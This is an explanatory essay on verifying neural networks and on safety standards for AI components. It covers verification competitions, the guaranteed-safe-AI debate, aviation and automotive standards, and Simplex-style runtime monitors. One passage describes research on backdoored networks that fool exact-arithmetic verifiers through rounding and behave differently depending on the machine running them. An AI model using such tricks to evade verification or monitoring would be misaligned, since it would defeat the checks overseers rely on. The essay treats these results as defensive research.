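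y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and that somebody wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method tracks the smallest and largest value each quantity could have. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, as does the second's. The sum is therefore at most 2, which is correct but doesn't prove the claim. The bound is loose because the method treats the two neurons as unrelated, when they can't both be positive at once.

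Splitting the problem into two cases takes this fact into account again. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron gives 0 and the first gives x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first gives 0 and the second gives x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so *y* is never above 1, which proves the claim. The bound can't be improved, because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give exactly 1. The same pair is a counterexample to the claim that *y* stays below 0.9.

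There is also a way to reach 1 without splitting. Write *d* for x₁ − x₂. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(*d*) never rises above the straight line from 0 at *d* = −1 to 1 at *d* = 1. This gives

ReLU(d) ≤ (1 + d)/2 and ReLU(−d) ≤ (1 − d)/2

Adding the two right-hand sides cancels *d* and leaves 1. The lines work better than the intervals because they record how each neuron depends on the inputs.

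### Why the cost grows

Verification programs combine these methods. They first calculate straight-line bounds for the whole network, layer by layer. In a large network the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up, so the bounds may be too loose to settle the question. If they are, the verifier uses a procedure called branch and bound. It picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and calculates tighter bounds for each. It drops any case that the new bounds settle and splits the others again. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

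Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases to check. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually eliminate most of these early, but no known method works for every network. A set of test problems from Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester shows why by turning logic puzzles into networks with a single hidden layer. Solving each puzzle means finding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. Some input to the network produces outputs within certain limits exactly when such a choice exists. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

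The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how it is built. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. Developers can also make a network easier to verify by training it so that its bounds stay tight.

### Collision avoidance, from days to two minutes

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier they tested on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, which advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, its developers had trained 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

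Because the inputs have a physical meaning, people can write rules about them. One of the ten rules is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This specification is partial, but it covers a range of distances, angles and speeds.

Checking each rule on every network it applies to gives 186 problems. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the rule holds in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific encounter in which a network breaks the rule as written, so an engineer can use it to decide whether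 to change the network or the rule.

Even a network that satisfied all ten rules might not prevent a collision. It could output "left" at one moment and "right" at the next, so that the aircraft flew straight on. A proof that rules this out has to include the aircraft's motion and cover the whole loop, in which the advice changes the aircraft's position and the new position changes the advice. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki, 2026) describes a separate competition for such closed-loop problems, whereas VNN-COMP deals with a network on its own.

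### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP's main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to vibecheck, which solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months using the coding tool Claude Code. An intentionally simple verifier that does no splitting solved 1,551, so nearly half the problems no longer need advanced methods.

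The 94% doesn't mean verifiers can handle 94% of the networks people use. The organisers' problems have to fit a time limit, and proposers often remove those that are too easy. Many of the networks are also small. The two image classifiers that use the transformer design, as modern language models do, have about 70,000 parameters each and classify only about 60% of their test photographs correctly. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems allow only one pixel to change.

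The domains can also be tiny. One set of problems concerns a robot's camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another concerns networks that screen messages to a chatbot, for example to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies them. The proof covers only the small network, and only for inputs within a box around the numbers for various rewordings of a sentence. A wording that nobody thought of may lie outside the box.

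The competition also includes a way to give image networks a more meaningful domain. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers joined the steering network to a second network that generates the camera image. The combined network takes as inputs the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A verifier can then check the steering for every position in a given range, which is much closer to what an engineer wants to know. But the result covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a wet taxiway at sunset.

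Training networks to be easy to verify makes larger proofs possible, but it has a major drawback. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained this way, each tested on 10,000 photographs.

| Photographs | Largest change to each colour value | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
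| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. In the second row, making proofs possible for a third of the photographs raises the network's error rate to over 40%. That would be a terrible trade for a car's camera, which mostly sees ordinary traffic and not the work of an attacker who can adjust individual pixels.

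The figure of 66.0% is also a statistical estimate, because each proof is about one photograph in the test set. For new photographs from the same source, the share would probably be within one percentage point of 66%, but for photographs from a different camera or country it could be anything. So the figure still depends on the operational profile, even though it is based on proofs.

Verifiers have bugs too. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and a tool called Agate gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that reported its counterexamples. vibecheck gave none. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.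 The designers of some problems now hide counterexamples in them. A longer-term goal is to make each verifier produce a proof that a separate program can check, as proof assistants such as Lean already do.

### A network that is safe only on paper

Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, but the network runs on a machine that rounds. A small network can show how much this matters. Let *x* lie between 0 and 1, and let

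h₁ = ReLU(x + 10¹⁶), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₂ − h₁ + 10¹⁶

In exact arithmetic *y* is always 0, because *x* and 10¹⁶ both cancel. In double precision with *x* = 1, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, as in the sum with a thousand ones, so h₁ is 10¹⁶. If the machine first computes 10¹⁶ − h₁ and then adds h₂, it gets 1. If it works from left to right, h₂ − h₁ rounds to −10¹⁶ and the answer is 0. A proof that *y* is always 0 therefore holds for the mathematical network and for the machine that works from left to right, but not for the one that adds the same three numbers in the other order.

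Several groups have used this gap to fool verifiers. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found images for which a complete verifier wrongly claimed that an ordinary trained network was robust. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor, a hidden part that changes the answer when a secret pattern appears in the image. The hidden part did nothing in exact arithmetic, so the verifier missed it, but rounding on a real machine switched it on. The researchers also found that changing the weights by tiny random amounts was a simple defence, because it disrupted the cancellation the backdoor relied on.

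Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations and guarantee that their bounds contain the exact answer. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity pointed out that this isn't enough, because the user gets the deployed machine's answer, which can differ from the exact one. They built networks that could detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently on different machines, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to them.

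The danger seems small for a network that its owner trained honestly. Its numbers are far below 10¹⁶, and a proof that the correct score is highest by a comfortable margin will still hold after ordinary rounding. A verifier could also calculate the worst error for any order of addition. For the final sum in the example, this error is about 4, far more than the values of *y* that matter, so the verifier would not certify that network. The danger is greater when the network comes from a stranger who knows which verifier the buyer will use.

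VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits slightly, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. Now a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the judging reproducible but can't settle borderline cases for every machine.

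### Proving an AI safe against a model of the world

All these proofs concern what a network outputs, but some researchers want to prove that an AI system's actions will not harm people. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building even artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) so that it provably satisfies requirements written by humans. They expected AI to make this feasible soon by writing the proofs and helping to work out what trained networks have learned. They called this approach the only path that guarantees control.

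The British government's research agency ARIA took up a related idea. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) argued that testing won't be reliable enough for systems that can exploit situations beyond human experience. Dalrymple proposed building mathematical models of the world that people can inspect, covering "the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing", and proving safety relative to them. Dalrymple conceded that verifying a fully general AI may be impossible, but thought that such an AI could help to solve particular problems in ways that people can certify.

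A 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divides the job among a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the model. The proof may be about probabilities. If it shows that the chance of harm is at most δ whenever the model is right, then

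P(harm) ≤ δ + P(the model is wrong)

If δ is one in a million and there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the guarantee only limits the chance of failure to about 1%. Nearly all of that 1% comes from doubt about the model, so a stronger proof would hardly lower it.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In the post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson doubts that anyone will get strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Dickson argues that, at best, people will prove things about rough approximations of a system's behavior over short periods. The plans for guaranteed safety go far beyond the mathematical models that structural engineers use to work out how much load a bridge can bear. According to Dickson, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules to reason from.

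Omohundro replied that the world has five million bridges, that many have stood for centuries, and that collapses are rare enough to make the news. Their designers followed rules that a program could check. An AI could design a bridge and supply a proof that the design follows them, and anyone could then check the proof without trusting the AI. Omohundro also thinks the known laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary human experience. When engineers rely on measured values, such as the load that wears out a ball bearing, they can still calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure.

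The argument about physics is the weakest of these. Even if the laws are complete, nobody can calculate from them how a city or a human body will behave. A commenter pointed out that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure. Engineers need experiments to find simpler models that work, and experiments never cover every condition.

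The bridge argument is better, but it doesn't prove safety. The rules for bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stay up. Another commenter was confident they could design a bridge that obeyed every rule and still fell down. An AI that searches millions of designs for the cheapest one that passes could produce such a bridge without any ill will, because the cheapest designs may be those that rely on a gap in the rules. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and saw this as a reason to write stricter rules and prove more.

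Omohundro and a critic also argued about the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in March 2024 when a container ship lost power and hit it, killing six people. Omohundro asked whether the bridge's designers could have planned for such an impact, and why the ship had no anchor that dropped automatically. The critic asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. Proving this from basic physics is hopelessly complicated, while proving it from a circuit diagram is trivial because the diagram assumes the power supply never fails. Someone has to choose a level of detail in between and list the threats, and the proof covers only those threats. Omohundro accepted that proofs can't prevent physical failures but thought they could bound how likely failures are and limit the damage.

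Omohundro was right to predict, in the replies, that AI would soon make verified proofs quick and cheap to produce. AI has since written the proofs about 123 software libraries. This removes an old objection to the whole programme, that nobody could afford the proofs, but it doesn't address Dickson's doubts, which are about the models.

Omohundro also argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design systems to be verifiable. This is a good reply to anyone who cites the halting problem, and the approach worked for seL4. The evidence for neural networks is less encouraging so far. The classifiers in the table were designed to be verifiable, and they lost much of their accuracy to gain a guarantee that covers only very small changes to an image.

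### Harmless to everything else

Even if the modelling problem were solved, at least for software, it would still be hard to state the requirement. A commenter who likes formal verification pointed out that one can prove that a program never overflows its memory, never runs two motors in opposite directions, or even always behaves exactly as its designer intended. These are all statements about the program itself.

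Proving a specification that the program will do no damage anywhere else would require a model of every machine the program might reach. An old database server, for example, may have an undiscovered bug that a sequence of normal requests would trigger, and a proof that the program never sends such a sequence would need a model of that server. The specification could forbid the program to affect anything at all, but a program that met it would be useless. Proving that a piece of synthetic DNA is harmless would be even harder, because a server is a digital machine whose every bit someone could copy, while the proof for DNA would need a comparable model of living things.

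Nobody in the discussion offered a way to write such a specification. That is enough for the critics' argument, and they don't have to show that one is impossible.

Omohundro answered by proposing a more modest goal. Proofs would protect the things that a hostile AI might attack, such as software, chips and cryptographic keys, rather than try to decide which DNA is safe or detect bad intentions inside a large network. For example, the owner of a database server can specify what it must do for every possible request without knowing anything about the programs that will send them. *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* similarly argues that a proof can block an attack nobody has foreseen, because it covers every input and not just a list of known tricks. Another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could still act outside the protected systems, for instance by building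 its own equipment somewhere out of sight. Omohundro thought this problem was potentially huge.

Even a proof about attackers covers only the kinds of attack in its model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, made this point in a 2013 post, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. One example was an encryption scheme Michael Rabin published in 1979, with a proof that reading the messages is as hard as finding the secret factors of a large number *n*. To encrypt a message *m*, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by *n*.

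Suppose *n* is 77, with secret factors 7 and 11. An attacker who can get the owner's device to decrypt a message chooses 10, squares it, divides by 77, and sends the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder, and the device may return 32 instead of 10. The difference between the two, 22, shares the factor 11 with 77, so the attacker now has the key. Rabin's theorem is still true, but it only covers attackers who can't ask for decryptions.

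ARIA's programme has since moved towards the kind of proof that Omohundro called low-hanging fruit. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* starts from the observation that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it. The programme aims to use AI for mathematical modelling and formal verification, above all to build secure software and hardware and to protect critical infrastructure. The plan still includes decision-making and the physical world, but it no longer starts with a model of everything people need to flourish.

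*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project whose researchers want machine-checked proofs for the software that runs language models for many customers at once. ARIA had given its reasoning in the call for proposals: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". A proof could show, for example, that one customer's questions never leak to another customer using the same graphics processor. People can write down that requirement precisely, but they can't yet do so for what makes a good answer to a customer's question.

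## How demanding should safety standards for AI components be?

Regulators sometimes have to judge a component when nobody can fully specify what it should do or measure how rarely it fails. They faced the measurement problem long before neural networks, because testing can't show in advance that software will fail less than once in a billion hours. They usually set limits on hardware failure rates and regulated how people develop software.

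### Numbers for hardware, methods for software

Many industries base their rules for electronic safety systems on the international standard IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a system works continuously, its rate of dangerous failures must be below 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1. The limit is ten times lower at each higher level, down to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. A system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shut-off valve, may fail on up to one demand in 10 at SIL 1 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

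Engineers can use the known failure rates of hardware parts to calculate whether the hardware meets these limits, but the calculation covers only physical faults. For design faults, IEC 61508 lists development methods and gives advice on them for each level. For example, it recommends formal methods for software requirements at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends them at SIL 4. The 2010 edition mentions one use of AI, correcting faults, and advises against it at SIL 2 and above.

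ISO 26262 takes a similar approach for cars. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could stay in control. Steering that locks at high speed gets the worst rating on all three, which puts it at the strictest level, ASIL D. For physical faults, ASIL D sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. For software, it requires stricter methods but sets no target failure rate.

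DO-178C, the standard for airborne software since 2011, grades programs by the worst effect a failure could have.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit for the whole system, per flight hour | Objectives for the software | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 5 |
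| D | Minor | No calculation required | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | None | 0 | 0 |

The hourly limits come from the regulators' rules for whole systems. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so engineers cannot derive one from the level for their calculations.

Many of the objectives concern testing. Suppose a warning should sound if an aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At Level C, the tests must run every line of the program that controls the warning. At Level B, they must also include a case where the warning sounds and one where it stays silent. At Level A, they must also show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome by itself.

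The supplement DO-333 lets developers meet some objectives with proofs instead of reviews or tests. They must justify the proof method and its assumptions, and still run some tests on the actual computer. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs when developing software for the A380.

### Does a good process make software reliable?

The limit for the whole system is 100 times stricter at Level A than at Level B, but Level A adds only two objectives and 12 independent checks for the software. Nobody has shown that these additions make a program 100 times more reliable. In 2003 Andrew German, who had analysed software for the C-130J transport aircraft, reported no clear difference between the number of anomalies in Level A and Level B code. His finding doesn't support the idea that a higher level means a much better program, though it is weak evidence about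 failures, because in IBM's records the number of faults in a program was a poor guide to how often it failed.

*Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report from the National Academies, recommended that developers state exactly what they claim about a system and give evidence for those claims. Following a good process would be only part of that evidence.

The usual reply is to cite aviation's record. Investigators have apparently never blamed a fatal airliner crash on code that departed from its requirements. Airliners fly some 60 million hours a year, so ten years without such a crash would put the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is impressive for all the software on board combined. But the record doesn't show how much DO-178C contributed. Redundant computers, pilots who can take over and careful investigation of minor incidents must all help, and a newcomer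 who met all 71 DO-178C objectives without them might do much worse.

The record also leaves out software that met its requirements when the requirements were wrong, as in the two 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of that software as less than catastrophic, so it did not have to show that no single failure could cause one. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor triggered the software. When a standard bases its requirements on the severity of a failure, whether they are strict enough depends on someone having judged that severity correctly.

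### What the rules for AI required in late 2026

DO-178C requires developers to trace every piece of code to a requirement. They can't do this for a trained network, because no single weight among its millions implements a particular requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) assessed whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning and outlined what a new one would need. SAE, an American engineering body, is writing that standard, named both ARP6983 and ED-324, with the European body EUROCAE. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft in early December.

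ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that a carmaker can use to argue for "the absence of unreasonable risk". It covers "output insufficiencies" as well as physical faults and systematic errors. For example, a network may fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume even though every chip works and the code has no mistakes.

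Other industries have a technical report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It warns that the behaviour of machine-learning functions is difficult to explain and their performance is difficult to guarantee. It also lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the obstacles to verification. A system that keeps learning in service gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. The report provides information but sets no requirements. Those are to come in a three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, they will cover AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and ordinary safety functions that protect people from an AI system.

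EASA, the European aviation regulator, published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning but leave generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A further proposal will apply them to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

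The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. Its strictest requirements are for "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in transport and in products such as surgical robots (European Commission, *AI Act*). Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article gives no failure rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions, and *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what should count as appropriate.

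A declared accuracy is weak evidence of safety by itself. A pedestrian detector that is right on 99% of images might miss each pedestrian in one image out of a hundred, an error the next image would usually correct, or it might miss one pedestrian in a hundred in every image until the car hits that person.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these requirements, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems whose intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the change took effect in July.

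| Rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | In print since December 2024. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (general) | In preparation. Comments on the draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (aviation) | Draft. EUROCAE's target is 31 December 2026, with supporting reports in June 2027 |
| EASA's AI rules | Proposal. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet answered them in September |
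| Article 15 of the AI Act | In force as law, but applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to products |

The date for Part 3 comes from a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The status of EASA's proposal comes from *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

Most of the rules written specifically for AI components are unfinished, and the delay may give manufacturers a reason to avoid changing their designs. Under the amended Act, a high-risk model on sale before the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

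### Stating where the system works

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. For a robotaxi, it might be city streets with speed limits up to 45 miles an hour, within a mapped area, in any weather except snow. As with other bounded domains, it matters whether someone stated the limits beforehand, whether the system can detect that it is about to exceed them, and what happens then.

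Some limits are easy to check. A car can measure its speed and position, and its software can reject a trip to a street outside the map. Conditions that affect the network but have no simple measurement, such as low sun on a wet road, are harder to recognise. A second network could check for unfamiliar images, but it may also make mistakes.

In EASA's framework, developers define an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain for the AI component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes a method. For a camera system that finds runways for a landing aircraft, the whole system's domain might be daylight approaches in good visibility. The AI component's domain would have to include details such as the range of camera angles,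 brightness and runway markings.

Even a well-defined domain is hard to cover with data. If ten such conditions matter and each has five bands, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations. A million test images would cover at most about a tenth of them, even with only one image for each. Testers therefore have to decide which combinations are common or dangerous enough to test, and for that they again need the operational profile.

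### A thousand errors a day

Suppose a component makes one error in a million uses, and a billion people each use it once a day. It will make about 1,000 errors a day, but a given person will see one about once in 2,700 years. Each user may therefore think the component is perfect while its maker receives a thousand complaints a day.

Whether 1,000 errors a day is acceptable depends on what they do. If *N* is the number of uses, *p* the chance of an error and *s* the chance that an error causes serious harm, then

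expected serious harms = N × p × s

The values of *s* in this table are invented, but they show how much the answer can vary when *p* is one in a million.

| Use | How often | Chance that an error does serious harm | Expected serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the next word in a message | 1 billion a day | Practically zero | Practically none |
| Checking doses of medicine | 1 billion a day | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a day |
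| Deciding whether a car should brake | 1 billion a day | 1 in 10 | 100 a day |
| Shutting down one reactor in an emergency | Once a year | Nearly certain | 1 in a million years |

To limit the braking system to one serious harm a year, its makers would have to reduce *p* to about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹. A failure at the reactor could be the worst in the table, yet the original component might be good enough there because operators would hardly ever use it. A single reliability figure for "safety-critical AI" would be far too strict for some of these uses or far too lax for others.

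Existing standards take severity into account but usually set their limits per device. ISO 26262 sets the same target for a million cars as for a hundred million. If 100 million cars each run for 300 hours a year and just meet the ASIL D figure for one hazard, there will be about 300 dangerous failures a year worldwide. Not all will cause a crash, but the total grows with the fleet. Scale matters more for AI, because one company can release the same model to a billion people within days.

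The average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen one at a time or all at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals on the same day. If the same number of crashes had been spread over ten years, they would have been a nuisance that each organisation could handle.

### The same bar as other critical parts

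People who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about how demanding the standards should be. Some argue that AI must meet the same standard as any other critical component. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, likewise argues that the label "AI" does not justify a lower level of control, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

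The demand that AI components meet the same safety standard as other software is hard to dispute if it refers to results, since it makes no difference to a passenger whether a neural network or an ordinary program caused the crash. If it means using the same methods, it would amount to a ban, because a neural network can't pass the traceability checks. If it means directly proving the same failure rate, no other software has ever met it. The remaining option is to require different evidence that is equally convincing, and people can reasonably disagree about when the evidence meets that requirement.

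EASA wants the evidence to be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently verifies everything an AI tool produces, the tool itself may not need approval. That seems sensible, and it means an AI model can write flight software, which would then go through the same checks as software written by a person.

A strict standard can also lead to more deaths if it rules out a useful component and nothing replaces it. A camera that warns drivers of 99% of the pedestrians in their path would fall far short of ASIL D, but without it drivers would get no warning. This argument is weaker if drivers come to expect the warnings and look less carefully themselves.

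### Better than what it replaces

Another view is that AI need only do better than the person or system it replaces. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars on the roads when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all of the 500 scenarios they modelled, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. These results depend on assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how readily people would adopt them. If early crashes turned the public against the technology, waiting might be better.

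A great advantage of this view is that it takes into account the harm people already do. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, so self-driving cars that reduced deaths by 10% would save about 4,000 lives a year. Anyone who rejects these cars because 36,000 people would still die has to justify forgoing that reduction.

But it matters which human drivers automated cars are compared with. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses "careful and competent human drivers", a higher bar than the average driver. Automated cars can also be safer on average but more dangerous for some people, for example if they protect their passengers well but hit more cyclists. And a bad update might cause a whole fleet to make the same mistake on the same night, which human drivers don't do. So a rule that compares averages also needs other rules, such as requiring each update to be released to a few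 cars first.

If the AI replaces a dependable machine, this view is at least as strict as the previous one. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, imitate a table of collision-avoidance advice, so they should be compared with that table, and outperforming an unaided pilot would not be enough.

### An unreliable part in a reliable system

A standard could also allow an AI component to be unreliable if the parts around it are reliable. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described one way to do this, called the Simplex architecture. A complicated controller normally runs the system, with a simple, thoroughly verified controller as backup. A runtime monitor switches to the backup if the system is about to reach a state from which the backup could not bring it to safety. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controls have a simpler backup based on those of the older 747.

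Suppose a network drives a car and the simple controller can only brake. If the car's speed is *v*, the brakes take a time *t* to respond, and they then slow the car at a rate *a*, it needs a stopping distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with a half-second delay and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance *d* is 10 + 33.3, or about 43 metres. The monitor must take over before an obstacle ahead is closer than that. Engineers can prove that the car will then stop in time if the obstacle is stationary and the brakes perform as the formula assumes. The proof holds whatever the network does, so nobody has to analyse the network.

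The difficulty is measuring the distance. If the monitor relies on the same network to detect obstacles, it will miss whatever the network misses. A separate radar would help, but perhaps less than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 10,000. If the monitor's failures are independent of the network's, a dangerous error gets through once in 10 million hours. But suppose half the network's dangerous errors happen in fog, and the monitor misses a tenth of those. Then one gets through about every 20,000 hours, 500 times as often.

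The simple controller also needs a safe action to take. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and even a car can do harm by pulling over. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, misclassified the collision, and then pulled over as it was designed to do after a crash, dragging her about six metres.

Many companies rely on a person to monitor the AI. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver, who was not watching the road. The better the AI is, the longer the supervisor goes without having to act. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and expects developers to plan for training, alerts and a workable way to take over.

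This approach is the most promising of the four where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, a proof checker can reject a bad proof from an untrustworthy model with almost no risk. The approach is least useful where the monitor would need to understand the situation as well as the AI does. It doesn't lower the safety standard for the whole system, and the monitor usually has to meet a stricter one.

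### When one failure is too many

Finally, some people hold that no failure rate is acceptable if a single failure could be catastrophic. One reason is that small risks add up. If a system has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance over a century is about 9.5%. Another reason is that safety engineering depends on learning from accidents. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules, and this can't work for an accident that leaves nobody to learn from it.

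Taken literally, the rule would forbid airliners, dams and nuclear reactors, all of which have some chance of catastrophic failure. Doing without a system can be dangerous too, since a town without a dam may flood. The rule also gives no guidance when every option carries some risk.

Aviation regulators have a more workable standard. They require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, which is the source of the 10⁻⁹ figure. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic one. An engineer can check the second requirement by studying the design, without relying on an estimate of a tiny probability. The 737 MAX would have failed this check if Boeing had rated the hazard correctly.

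The same requirement would suit AI well. No single network's output could then launch a weapon or open a dam's gates. Two copies of a network would count as one, because they share every design fault, and two networks trained on the same data might share many faults too. Even this may be too weak for disasters that would end any chance of correction, and whoever wants to build the system should have to show that it can't cause one. For most components, though, it makes more sense to decide how much harm the whole system may do and work out from that how reliable each part must be. Where the AI takes over a human's job, its safety record should at least match the human one.

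### Models that have no domain

All of this assumes that the AI has a known purpose. A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT accepts any text, and people use it to write poems, check contracts and ask about chest pains. It has no operational design domain, so nobody can list the hazards, estimate *s*, or choose representative tests. It also has no simple safe action to fall back on, because refusing to answer can do harm too.

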